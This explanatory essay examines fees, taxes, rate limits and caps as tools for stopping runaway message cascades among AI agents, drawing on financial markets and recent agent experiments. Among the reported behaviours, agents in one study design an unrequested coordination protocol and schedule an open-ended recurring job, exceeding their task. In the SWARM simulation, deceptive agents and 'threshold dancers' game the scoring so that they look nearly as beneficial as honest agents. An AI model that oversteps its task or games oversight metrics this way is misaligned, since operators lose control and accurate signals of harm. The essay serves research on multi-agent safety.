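# Friction costs as a safety tool for high-frequency interactions between AI agents

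## What is the proposal, and what is it meant to prevent?

A friction cost is a fee, delay or required computation that someone deliberately attaches to an interaction to discourage excessive use. Examples include a tax on share trades and the small computational puzzle that some websites make a visitor's browser solve before the page loads. Since 2025 some AI safety researchers have proposed imposing friction costs on AI agents when they deal with one another. They want to prevent runaway dynamics, in which each action triggers on average more than one further action and activity grows faster than people can intervene.

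An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works through a task on its own by calling a tool or a website, reading the result and choosing the next step. Agents increasingly work together. For a financial report, one agent might assign others to collect market news, extract figures from company filings and run the calculations. Two standards make such arrangements easier to build. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to data and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents find one another and exchange tasks.

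Dealing with other people takes time, which limits how much of it anyone does. A person looking for a cheap hotel room might ring five hotels, while an agent can query five thousand and check each one again every minute for a change in price. The agent's owner pays only for computation, which providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* lists one Anthropic model at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, reading a 500-word message and sending a 150-word reply costs about half a cent. A price request that involves no writing costs far less. The hotels still have to process every query, and the sender pays nothing towards that.

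### A micro-tax on dealings between agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a micro-tax on interactions between AI agents. It considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, will first appear as a network of narrower agents pooling their skills. Making each agent safe separately would not guarantee that the network as a whole behaved safely. The paper therefore proposes that agents trade inside a supervised market whose rules, including the micro-tax, discourage dangerous collective behaviour.

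They expect "agentic spam" when one more action costs an agent almost nothing. An agent may negotiate by brute force, sending offer after offer until one is accepted. It may poll a service many times a second to check for changes, or send other agents many variations of a hostile message to find one that gets through. They add that such traffic risks causing flash crashes, sudden collapses like those that have hit financial markets. They model the remedy on the Tobin tax, a very small tax on transactions that the economist James Tobin proposed in the 1970s to slow currency speculation.

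At a hypothetical rate of a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that books a hotel after forty messages pays four cents, which its owner will hardly notice. An agent that sends a million offers overnight pays $1,000. The tax falls mainly on those who rely on volume, and nobody has to read the messages or judge their purpose.

A per-interaction fee like this is cruder than the other charges in the paper because it is the same for every message, whatever its content. Tomašev and colleagues also propose a Pigouvian fee, equal to the harm done, on actions that burden others, such as filling a shared database with repetitive text. They would let automatic safeguards raise transaction costs wherever activity suddenly accelerates. They discuss the micro-tax in only a few sentences, without setting a rate, saying who would collect it or reporting a trial. They grant that it is "not without risks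 or downsides" but don't say what these are.

### High-frequency negotiation

Brute-force negotiation could become the ordinary way of doing business. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a few months earlier, describes two people who want the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. Each has a personal assistant that knows its user's tastes. One user cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. The assistants bid and bargain through a booking agent, and one may give way in return for digital currency, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user.

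This arrangement has no rule for when the assistants should stop negotiating. If another hundred rounds are nearly free and might win a slightly better deal, each user has reason to want an assistant that plays them. Once one side has a faster assistant, the other side wants a faster one too. The authors call the likely result high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading, in which automated systems send and cancel orders within fractions of a second. They expect it could become as important to future societies as high-frequency trading is now.

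They are unsure whether this would be bad. The extra computation could count as effort to find out what people want and reach agreement. But early studies suggest that more capable assistants win better deals for their users, and more bargaining gives that advantage more chances to matter. A fee would also affect two different kinds of bargaining. If the assistants discover in round six that one user would gladly swap the beach for a gym, that round makes both users better off. If they then spend rounds seven to seven thousand dividing a fixed saving of $20, the users gain nothing as a pair, however the money is split. A flat fee per message costs the same in either case, so it helps only to the extent that useless rounds outnumber useful ones. That is plausible for haggling over price and much less certain for complicated deals with many terms.

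### How an order book works

Most of the evidence on friction costs comes from financial exchanges, which have dealt with very fast automated traders for decades. An exchange keeps an order book for each share or contract, a running list of offers to buy and sell. Suppose buyers of one company's stock are offering $10.00 for 300 shares, $9.99 for 500 and $9.90 for 2,000, while the cheapest seller asks $10.02. The two-cent gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price is the bid-ask spread. Anyone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses two cents, so the spread is a standard measure of the cost of trading.

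Suppose someone sends an order to sell 1,000 shares at whatever price is available. The exchange matches it with the best offers to buy: 300 shares at $10.00, then 500 at $9.99, then 200 at $9.90. The best remaining offer is ten cents lower than before. If there had been offers to buy 5,000 shares at $10.00, the price would not have moved. Liquidity is how easily a given amount can be traded without moving the price, and volatility is how much the price fluctuates over a given period. When liquidity is low, ordinary orders move the price a lot.

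Many of the offers in the book belong to market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and who earn the difference between the two prices. They risk losing money when an offer goes out of date. If bad news arrives while a market maker still offers $10.00 for a share now worth $9.80, someone quicker will sell to it at the old price. Market makers therefore cancel and replace their orders all day, and most of the messages an exchange receives lead to no trade. Being able to cancel lets them quote narrow spreads, but it also means their liquidity can vanish. If the market maker behind the two best offers in the example withdraws them, the same order for 1,000 shares sells entirely at $9.90.

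### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 this happened on a very large scale in the United States. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report that September. Prices had been falling all day on worries about European government debt, and offers to buy had grown scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The company had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

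High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They do not like to hold large positions, so from about 2:41 they began selling the contracts on, often to one another. This raised the total trading volume, and because the fund's program set its pace by volume, it sold faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators compared this trading to a game of hot potato. By then the buy orders in the order book were worth less than 1 percent of their value that morning, and the price had fallen more than 5 percent in under five minutes.

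At 2:45:28 a circuit breaker on the futures exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses or slows activity when a danger signal crosses a threshold. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. But the disruption had already spread to individual shares, where many automated traders had withdrawn from the market. Over 20,000 trades were made at prices more than 60 percent away from those a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less and some at $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Most share prices had returned to sensible levels by about 3 p.m.

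Tomašev and colleagues present the crash as a warning for agent markets because a collapse among agents could spill over into the ordinary economy. The comparison is fair, since the harm came from a feedback loop between programs that each did what their owners intended. Using the exchange's transaction records, Andrei Kirilenko and co-authors found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Their usual trading became dangerous in a thin market with one very large, price-insensitive seller. A cost that discouraged this trading on 6 May would therefore have discouraged it on every other day too, when it did little damage and may have helped other traders. A small tax would also hardly have slowed the fund's program, which sold regardless of price.

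### Eleven days and $47,000

The most often told story about AI agents in a loop is much less well attested. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens by presenting it as fact. In this account, a team deployed four research agents in late 2025, two of them fell into a loop of clarification requests, and after eleven days the team found a bill of $47,000. *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days* (Goryachev, 2026) also calls it a real, documented incident. Ye and Tan cite a Tech Startups article of 14 November 2025, which they credit to T. Kusireddy. Anhaia traces the story to an earlier Medium post.

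The fullest retelling is ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025). It identifies the team as GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to prevent such failures, and warns that the story is also a sales pitch. In this version, the agents were researching market data. Agent A asked Agent B for help, B asked A for clarification, and neither had a rule for ending the exchange.

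The published figures are inconsistent. The weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 add up to $25,658, a little over half of the headline sum. The costs also rose over four weeks, although the loop reportedly lasted eleven days. There may be an innocent explanation, such as charges that arrived after the fourth week. But ZenML, Anhaia and Ye and Tan add no invoice, log or second witness, so the only evidence is the account of a company with something to sell. The mechanism is believable, but the sum should not be used as evidence of how much harm such loops do.

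*Agents of Chaos* (2026) offers better evidence for the mechanism. Researchers tried to provoke a loop by asking two agents, Ash and Flux, to relay each other's messages, and the conversation went on for at least nine days. In one attempt, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself. The nine-day exchange used about 60,000 tokens, which comes to 90 cents even at the higher of the two prices above. Agents that send one reply to each message can keep a loop going indefinitely without making it grow, and such a loop may cost very little.

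*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looked for the same fault in the code of real agent projects and examined 74 suspected infinite loops. Typically, a program sent a rejected answer back to the model for another try, with no limit on the number of tries. The main dangers were runaway bills and other users being blocked from the model, each present in 95.6 percent of the findings.

A better-sourced case involved a single agent. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, described it in a report on AI risk, which Pogorelec (2026) covered in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays the details. A financial company had assigned an agent to reconcile its accounts. When the agent reached a corrupted entry, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent retried more than 15,000 times in under an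 hour. The retries disrupted live business transactions and ran up a $50,000 bill.

These calls already cost over $3 each, and a tax of a tenth of a cent would have added about $15 to the $50,000. The alleged $47,000 loop also incurred a charge for every message. The charges had no effect in either case because nothing connected the spending to a decision to stop. Ye and Tan blame the lack of stop conditions, budget limits and live cost monitoring, and Anhaia thinks a cap of $50 per conversation would have ended the loop in its first week. All eight of the agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compare already offered limits on repetitions and running time. Accidental loops are therefore a weak argument for micro-taxes. A better target is an operator who deliberately sends a flood of cheap messages and watches what it costs.

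### The case for keeping interaction cheap

Many economists see low transaction costs as the main benefit of AI agents. They build on Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 and 1960 that these costs shape much of economic life. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other party, learning what they would accept, agreeing on terms and checking that everyone keeps to them. When they are low, people can settle even conflicts over noise or pollution by bargaining, but high transaction costs prevent deals that everyone would have gained from.

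Suppose a night flight earns an airline $20,000 and wakes 30,000 people, each of whom would pay a dollar to sleep. The residents could pay the airline $20,000 to cancel the flight and be $10,000 better off, but no one is going to collect a dollar from each of them. Personal agents might, using perhaps ten messages per resident. A tax of a tenth of a cent on each of those 300,000 messages would total $300, leaving most of the $10,000 gain. At four cents a message, the tax would be $12,000, which is more than the gain, so the deal would fail. Counting messages doesn't distinguish a large, useful negotiation from spam.

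Peyman Shahidi and co-authors make the economic case in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, which would make workable some market arrangements that used to take too much effort. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), by Sébastien Krier of Google DeepMind, goes further and imagines agents negotiating for ordinary people over the side effects of other people's actions. Krier also co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* with four others. The views in his two papers are compatible, since a tax can be small enough to leave most bargaining alone, but the papers lean toward opposite answers on whether a lower cost of interaction is good news.

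Shahidi and co-authors concede that easy interaction causes its own problems, including congestion. If applying for a job takes no effort, every agent applies for every job, and employers can no longer tell who is interested. Making messages easy to send also doesn't prevent bad faith: a resident under the flight path can still claim not to mind the noise and let the neighbours pay. Tomašev and colleagues think high transaction costs improve safety for reasons other than limiting spam. They write that if agents remain costly to deploy and connect, the network stays sparse and any dangerous collective intelligence arrives later. If the costs fall to nearly zero, the network may grow faster than the safeguards. On this view, some of the deals Krier hopes for are part of the risk.

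### Harm prevented, activity displaced, useful activity lost

This disagreement is partly about facts, and measuring three outcomes would help to settle it for any particular friction cost. The most important outcome is the harm prevented by making runaway episodes less frequent or smaller. It is also the hardest to measure, because such episodes are rare. A market can go years without a flash crash, with or without a tax on trades, so researchers usually measure proxies such as volatility instead.

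Displaced activity is traffic that continues elsewhere. Migration is when activity moves from a place that charges for it or limits it to one that does not, such as from a taxed agent market to an untaxed one. Identity splitting is when an operator facing a limit on each account stays in the same place but spreads the work over many accounts. In both cases the official message count falls while the danger remains, possibly in a place that nobody monitors.

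Useful activity lost covers the deals, searches and price offers that people would have valued but that no longer take place. On an exchange, it shows up as wider spreads and thinner order books. Among agents, it would be a hotel room never found, or a night flight that still wakes people because no deal was made to prevent it, and these losses leave no record. A tax could cut traffic by the same 40 percent by removing spam, driving it elsewhere or stopping bargaining.

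## How could a fee or a limit stop a runaway loop?

A fee makes some replies in a loop not worth sending. Whether this ends the loop depends on m, the average number of further messages that each message triggers.

If each message triggers m others on average, the expected total, counting the first message, is 1 + m + m² + m³ + …. When m is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − m), which gives two messages at m = 0.5 and ten at m = 0.9. When m is above 1, each round of replies is on average larger than the last, and the expected total has no limit. Epidemics have the same threshold, since a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average.

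Growth just above the threshold starts slowly. At m = 1.2, one message leads on average to six messages in the tenth round of replies, 9,100 in the fiftieth and 83 million in the hundredth. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) found that when a comment drew a reply on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post, the median wait was 4.55 seconds. At that pace, a hundred rounds take less than eight minutes.

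Chance strongly affects whether a cascade survives its first few rounds. If the number of replies to each message follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, a cascade averaging m = 1.2 replies per message still has a 69 percent chance of dying out without intervention. A system can therefore be above the threshold for some time while most of its cascades die out.

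Moltbook was far below the threshold in its first week, early in 2026. Posts that drew any comments averaged 5.57 direct comments. Each direct comment drew an average of 0.153 replies, and each of those replies drew only 0.008. With m at about 0.154, the formula predicts 6.6 comments per post, close to the 6.43 that Eziz counted. There was no runaway loop for a fee to prevent. But the site's ranking of posts may have kept replies down, and agents bargaining over money have more reason to reply than Moltbook's agents, which were chatting.

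### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Without a fee, m is 1.2. Each follow-up message has a private value, which is what its sender expects to gain from it after paying for computation. These values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 cent, so many messages are worth very little and a few are worth a lot. A sender who cares about cost sends a message only if it is worth more than the fee. With a fee f, a share exp(−f/mean) of the messages is still sent.

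A fee of 0.2 cents leaves 82 percent of follow-ups, which lowers m to 0.98 and makes the expected total about 57 messages. A fee of 0.5 cents lowers m to 0.73 and the total to fewer than four. The threshold fee is 0.18 cents.

| Fee per message | m, ordinary times | Expected total | m, stakes ten times higher | Expected total | Ordinary messages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | No limit | 1.20 | No limit | 0% |
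| 0.2 cents | 0.98 | 57 | 1.18 | No limit | 18% |
| 0.5 cents | 0.73 | 3.7 | 1.14 | No limit | 39% |
| 2 cents | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 57 | 86% |

A fee just above 0.18 cents is cheap but unreliable, because small changes in m matter most near the threshold. If m without the fee were 1.25, the 0.2-cent fee would only lower it to 1.02, and the cascade could still grow without limit. Even at 0.98, where the average cascade is 57 messages, the standard deviation is about 430 if replies follow a Poisson distribution. Most cascades are short, but a few reach thousands of messages. The 0.5-cent fee cuts the standard deviation to six messages.

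The 0.2-cent fee also removes 18 percent of ordinary messages, if their values follow the same distribution. These are the messages that senders value least, and they account for under 2 percent of the total value of messages to their senders. The calculation excludes any value to recipients, such as a hotel that might gain a booking from an enquiry the guest's agent thought hardly worth making.

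Now suppose a crisis makes the average follow-up worth 10 cents to its sender, ten times as much as before. The 0.2-cent fee now deters only 2 percent of messages and leaves m near 1.18. A fee of about 1.8 cents would be needed to bring m down to 1. An operator could charge 1.8 cents all the time to be safe, but in ordinary times this would remove 84 percent of messages and more than half of the total value that senders get from messages.

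### Feedback can strengthen in a crisis

The example keeps the underlying m at 1.2, but in real markets m may rise during a crash. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated the equivalent number for the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 Flash Crash. They counted changes in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, and fitted a model in which some changes respond to news and others are triggered by earlier changes. On the afternoon of the crash, the average number of changes directly triggered by each change rose from 0.72 to 0.95. By the formula above, the average chain grew from fewer than four price changes to twenty.

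On 27 April 2010, a cut in Greece's credit rating caused a fall in prices similar to the one on 6 May, but the ratio stayed normal. This suggests that traders were reacting to the news more than to one another. The pace of trading rose at a similar rate on both days until about 2:30 p.m., so a monitor that counted only trades could not have told the two days apart. By then, the ratio was already abnormal on 6 May.

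Researchers disagree about how much the ratio varies. Filimonov and Sornette found that it rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007, as automated trading spread. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) describes later work that found no such rise and put the ratio very close to 1 throughout. The estimate depends partly on how the model treats the fastest reactions. If the higher estimate is right, markets are always near the threshold, and even a weak deterrent could shorten chains a lot. At m = 0.99, the average chain has 100 events, and removing a tenth of the follow-ups cuts it to about nine.

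Language-model agents also react more strongly when many others have acted. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. In populations where agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, a few songs came to dominate, and their appeal mattered less and less. The agents generally followed the crowd far more than people do, and their cascades were less likely than people's to correct themselves.

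*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a way to forecast such cascades. Each agent decided whether to share a post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. The researchers measured how one agent responded to different numbers of sharers, and could then predict whether a post would spread through a whole network and how many initial sharers that would take. An operator who measures m on a quiet day may therefore get a figure well below 1 for a network where a cascade would start once enough agents had shared, and a fee based on that figure would be too low.

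### Low value is different from high harm

A flat fee stops the messages that are worth least to their senders, which are not necessarily the harmful ones. A fee of 0.2 cents stops an agent from sending a harmless courtesy confirmation worth 0.1 cents, but a fraudster whose hostile messages earn $5 each on average will keep sending them until the fee reaches $5. A trader trying to sell before a price falls further may gain thousands of dollars from a single order, and no fee that ordinary users would tolerate will prevent that order. Flat fees work best against behaviour such as blind polling, where each message is nearly worthless to the sender and the harm comes from the number sent.

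A large cascade can also be useful. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning and research tasks. Most cascades of delegation and criticism were small, but a few were very large. Extreme cascades became more common as teams grew. Venkatesh and Cui consider large cascades essential for hard problems. Problems arose when agents opened new lines of work faster than they combined the results. When agents were made to merge their findings whenever this gap grew too wide, teams completed more tasks and the large cascades continued. A fee per message would also have charged agents for this merging.

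### Charging for the harm

A Pigouvian fee, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, instead charges the sender for the harm each message does to others. If the delay from a price query costs other users 0.3 cents, the sender pays 0.3 cents. It then has reason to send only queries worth more than 0.3 cents to it. Harmless messages are free. In a cascade, each sender pays only for the direct harm of its own message, because also charging the first sender for the later messages would count the same harm twice.

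Tomašev and colleagues suggest how software might calculate such a fee for a shared database, where near-copies of existing entries make everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The operator could compare each new entry with existing ones and charge a high fee for text that is 95 percent redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information. The researchers admit that repetition is sometimes useful, so each kind of database would need its own measure of an entry's value.

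The main difficulty is finding a measure that tracks the harm. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that marginal harm is often hard to estimate, so governments end up taxing a measurable stand-in. If the stand-in tracks the harm badly, the tax is too low on harmful activity or too high on useful activity. They also discuss the objection that companies may pay and carry on. This is the intended result of a correct Pigouvian fee, because companies will pay it only for activity that is worth more than the harm it does. If the fee is too low, they will also continue activity that does more harm than it is worth to them.

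The harm from an extra message between agents also changes from second to second. Suppose a booking service can handle 1,000 queries a second. An extra query delays nobody until the service reaches that limit, but any query beyond it may hold up everyone behind it. Setting a fee for rare disasters is even harder. If a crash would cost $1 billion and one extra message raises its probability by one in a trillion, the right fee is a tenth of a cent. But nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, and the fee would be wrong by the same factor as the estimate.

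### Agents that ignore the price

All this assumes that senders weigh the cost of a message against its value. An agent might not, and we would need experiments to find out whether today's agents do. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) describes agents that read an unchanged file several times or repeat a database query whose answer they already have.

An agent that ignores cost keeps sending messages until its budget runs out. If it has $50 and each message costs half a cent in computation, it sends 10,000 messages. A fee of 0.2 cents per message reduces this to about 7,100 but doesn't otherwise change the agent's behavior. If the agent has no budget limit, the fee just adds to the bill. The owner may eventually see the bill and fix the agent, but a fast loop will have done its damage long before then.

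A budget or a limit on repetitions also has to cover the loop it is meant to stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* confirmed 68 endless loops in 47 of the 6,549 projects it searched. Some developers had left out the limits that their frameworks offered, and others had put limits where they did not count the repeated step. In one project, the program called the model again each time the model generated another web search request, and added every request to a growing conversation. The loop could end only if the model stopped generating search requests.

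### Capping the speed

A rate limit works even if the agent ignores cost. The usual method is the token bucket. The bucket holds at most b tokens, and the system adds r tokens per second until it is full. Each action uses one token (unrelated to the tokens that language models process), and an agent with an empty bucket has to wait or give up. In any period of T seconds, an agent can take at most b + rT actions. With b = 100 and r = 10, an agent with a full bucket can act 100 times at once, but no more than 700 times in a minute.

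Suppose the cascade with m = 1.2 passes through one such bucket, with a new round of replies every second. The cascade grows freely at first and uses up the stored permits after about twenty seconds. After that, ten messages get through each second and trigger twelve more, of which two are blocked for lack of a permit. The loop continues at ten messages a second, or 36,000 an hour, for as long as the agents keep replying. If the agents retry the blocked messages, a backlog builds up, and traffic jumps as soon as someone lifts the limit. The bucket stops the growth and gives people time to step in, but it doesn't lower m.

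Many harmful loops are too slow to trigger a limit on calls per second. The accounting agent with the $50,000 bill averaged a little over four calls a second, well within a limit of ten. The two agents in *Agents of Chaos* that relayed each other's messages for nine days used fewer than five word fragments a minute. They designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and one of them scheduled a recurring job to check for new messages indefinitely. A limit on the total number of messages in a conversation would have ended this exchange.

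Rate limits also depend on counting identities correctly. Unless the limit applies to the operator as a whole, an operator with 1,000 accounts gets 1,000 buckets and can send 700,000 messages a minute. A fee per message doesn't have this weakness, since a million messages cost the same from one account as from a thousand.

### When a cap beats a fee

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a regulator should set a price and when it should set a quantity. A regulator who knew everything could get the same result either way, but real regulators have to guess what their rules will cost. With AI agents, the regulator wants restraint, meaning messages not sent. The benefit of restraint is the harm avoided, and its cost is the value that senders lose. If the regulator misjudges that value, a fee produces the wrong amount of traffic, while a cap produces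 the planned amount but makes senders lose more or less than the regulator expected.

Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the cost of a little more restraint. C″ is how quickly that cost rises as restraint increases. B″ is how quickly the benefit of a little more restraint changes, and it is negative because each further step does less good. The sign of B″ + C″ determines whether a fee or a cap is better. A cap is better when the sum is negative, which means the benefit curve bends more sharply than the cost curve. Greater uncertainty makes the choice more important but doesn't change which option is better.

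Near a runaway threshold, the benefit curve bends sharply. In the example with m = 1.2, blocking 10 percent of follow-ups lowers m to 1.08, so the expected total still has no limit. Blocking 20 percent brings the expected total down to 25 messages, and blocking 30 percent brings it to about six. Nearly all the benefit comes within a narrow range, and a fee based on a wrong guess about senders can miss that range. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would leave the number uncertain, and too few would mean disaster, so it is better to order the flights even if some cost more than necessary.

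Weitzman adds in a footnote that the case for a cap grows stronger when restraint requires the greatest sacrifice at the same times that it is most valuable. In a panic, a fixed fee lets traffic rise because each agent has the most to gain from sending, even though everyone else would benefit most from its restraint at that moment.

The argument for fees is strongest when there are many senders with unrelated needs. If each agent is capped at 700 messages a minute, one in the middle of a valuable negotiation has to stop when it reaches the cap, even if others are idle. A fee lets it pay to continue. Weitzman shows that this advantage grows with the number of independent producers and shrinks as their costs move together. A thousand agents planning different holidays are close to independent, but not if they all run on the same model and react to the same piece of bad news. The same population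 might therefore suit a fee on most days and a cap when such news arrives.

*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to tradable permits and finds that fixed limits can do better when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Letting agents trade unused permits would seem to combine the flexibility of a fee with the certainty of a cap, but messages to different services are poor substitutes for one another. If an agent sends a weather service 1,000 fewer queries and sells the permits to a stock-trading agent, the weather service gains capacity it may not need while the stock exchange receives 1,000 more orders.

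## What have experiments with AI agents found so far?

Few researchers have charged AI agents for dealing with one another and measured what happened. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) come closest to testing the micro-tax in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, where they taxed interactions between simulated agents at six rates. As the tax rose, the agents became much poorer and the average interaction became slightly more harmful. But the agents followed fixed scripts and could not adapt to the tax, so the experiment did not test the main way a tax is supposed to work, which is by changing agents' behavior.

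### The SWARM simulation

The simulation, called SWARM, is small. Each run has 5 to 10 agents and lasts 20 rounds of 15 steps. At each step, one agent proposes an interaction to another, and the proposal is accepted or rejected.

Honest agents try to complete tasks well. Opportunistic agents take the largest immediate gain and ignore harm to others. Deceptive agents look helpful but achieve nothing, and adversarial agents try to do as much harm as possible. Some adversarial agents behave well for a while after a penalty and then resume doing harm. Cautious agents deal only with partners that have a clean record, while "threshold dancers" behave just well enough to avoid a penalty.

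SWARM does not label an interaction good or bad. It estimates the probability p that the interaction was beneficial, which Aiersilan and Savitt call a soft label. The estimate starts from a score v between −1 and 1. Progress on the task makes up 40 percent of the score. The amount of rework, objections from automatic checks and the partner's engagement make up 20 percent each. The simulation then converts the score into a probability:

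p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

An honest agent that scores 0.8 for progress, with no rework or objections and no change in engagement, has v = 0.72 and p = 0.81. A deceptive agent that makes no progress, but avoids rework and objections and gets the maximum score for engagement, has v = 0.60 and p = 0.77. A deceptive agent that pretends well can therefore get nearly the same soft label as an honest one.

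The toxicity of a run is the average of 1 − p over all accepted interactions. The formula keeps p between 0.12 and 0.88, so even a perfect interaction has a toxicity of 0.12. But one appendix table lists an average p of 0.098 for adversarial agents, so it must be based on different settings or contain an error.

The two agents in an interaction share an expected surplus, S = p·s⁺ − (1 − p)·s⁻, where s⁺ is the gain if the interaction is beneficial and s⁻ is the loss if it is harmful. The expected harm to everyone else is E = (1 − p)·h, where h is the size of the harm. The agent that proposed the interaction receives

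π = θS − τ − c − ρE + wr

Here θ is the agent's share of the surplus, τ is any payment to its partner, and c covers taxes and other charges. The term ρE is the part of the harm that the agent must pay for, and wr is the value of the change in its reputation. The partner's payoff has the same form, except that the partner gets the rest of the surplus and receives τ.

### What happened when the tax rose

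Aiersilan and Savitt ran each tax rate with the same five seeds (the starting numbers for the computer's random choices) and averaged the results. The population had three honest agents, two opportunistic, one deceptive and one adversarial.

| Tax rate | Toxicity | Welfare | Welfare before tax (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.294 | 136.15 | 136.2 |
| 5% | 0.297 | 121.05 | 127.4 |
| 10% | 0.300 | 108.50 | 120.6 |
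| 15% | 0.304 | 98.74 | 116.2 |
| 20% | 0.307 | 90.79 | 113.5 |
| 30% | 0.313 | 72.40 | 103.4 |

Welfare fell by 47 percent between the lowest and highest tax rates. Toxicity rose with each increase, and the total rise was about twice the standard deviation between seeds at the highest rate. Aiersilan and Savitt call the tax "a pure deadweight loss" in this setting, meaning a loss that benefits nobody. SWARM's software documentation lists the effects of a transaction tax as "Reduce exploitation, cost welfare", but the sweep found lower welfare and no sign of reduced exploitation.

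However, toxicity is an average per accepted interaction, so it can rise while total harm falls. If the 30 percent tax had cut accepted interactions from 100 to 70, the expected number of harmful ones would have dropped from 29 to 22, even though the average rose. The results for each tax rate do not include the number of interactions. Runaway dynamics are dangerous because of their volume, so a safety measure for them has to count total harm.

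Other controls were also in force alongside the tax. The results with a 10 percent tax are identical to those of a scenario called strict governance, which also had random audits, decaying reputations and a circuit breaker that froze agents with a toxicity above 0.35. The market was therefore already heavily policed when the tax was zero. A tax might do more where nothing else restrains the agents.

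The circuit breaker affected toxicity more than the tax did. Raising its threshold from 0.35 to 0.50 increased toxicity from 0.300 to 0.333 and welfare from 108.50 to 143.88. Lowering it to 0.20 also increased toxicity, to 0.335, and cut welfare to 38.21. Audits made almost no difference, with toxicity staying at about 0.30 whether the simulation audited none of the interactions or half of them.

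Aiersilan and Savitt's main finding is that strict governance cut welfare by 40 percent, from 181.38 to 108.50, without reducing toxicity. But the two scenarios differed in more than governance. The baseline had three honest agents, one opportunistic agent and one deceptive agent, while the strict scenario added another opportunist and an adversary. Toxicity was 0.300 in both, which could mean that the controls had no effect or that they offset the damage from the two additional bad agents. The payoffs also differed, with an interaction at p = 0.7 producing a surplus of 1.10 in the baseline and 1.30 under strict governance. Removing only the tax from the strict scenario raises welfare to 136.15, which closes a little over a third of the gap.

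### Counting tax revenue as a loss

A tax moves money from the agents to a collector, who can spend it or give it back. SWARM's payoff formula subtracts the tax and has no term that returns the revenue to anyone. If welfare is the sum of the payoffs, all the revenue counts as lost.

Another of the study's sweeps indicates that welfare works this way. Aiersilan and Savitt raised ρ, the fraction of the harm each agent must pay for, from 0 to 1. Toxicity stayed at 0.3150, while welfare fell in a straight line from 262.14 to −67.51. The interactions were apparently the same at every setting, and the fall in welfare was the sum of the charges.

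At ρ = 0.5, the two agents together pay for the harm exactly once, so the calculated welfare of 97.32 is their gain minus the harm to everyone else. This would be the right figure at every setting, because the harm occurs whether or not anyone pays for it. But the calculation leaves the harm out at ρ = 0 and subtracts it twice at ρ = 1.

*System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, the SWARM project's web page, reports a similar distortion. Populations with 20 percent honest agents reached 55 percent higher welfare than fully honest ones. This is described there as a measurement artifact that disappears once ρ reaches 0.5.

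According to the page, the tax is a percentage deducted from payoffs. If so, agents who kept 72.40 after a 30 percent tax had earned about 103.4 before it, as the last column of the table shows. They paid about 31 in tax, which is nearly half of the apparent loss of 64 and leaves a loss of 33, still a large one. But according to the paper, the tax falls on the transfer between the two agents, so this split is only an estimate.

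In a companion run, a 15 percent tax lowered welfare from 165.1 to 140.0, while toxicity stayed between 0.31 and 0.34. By the same estimate, the agents earned 164.7 before tax, almost the same as in the run without a tax. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute the fall in welfare to a substantial drop in the number of interactions, but the tax payments alone could account for nearly all of it.

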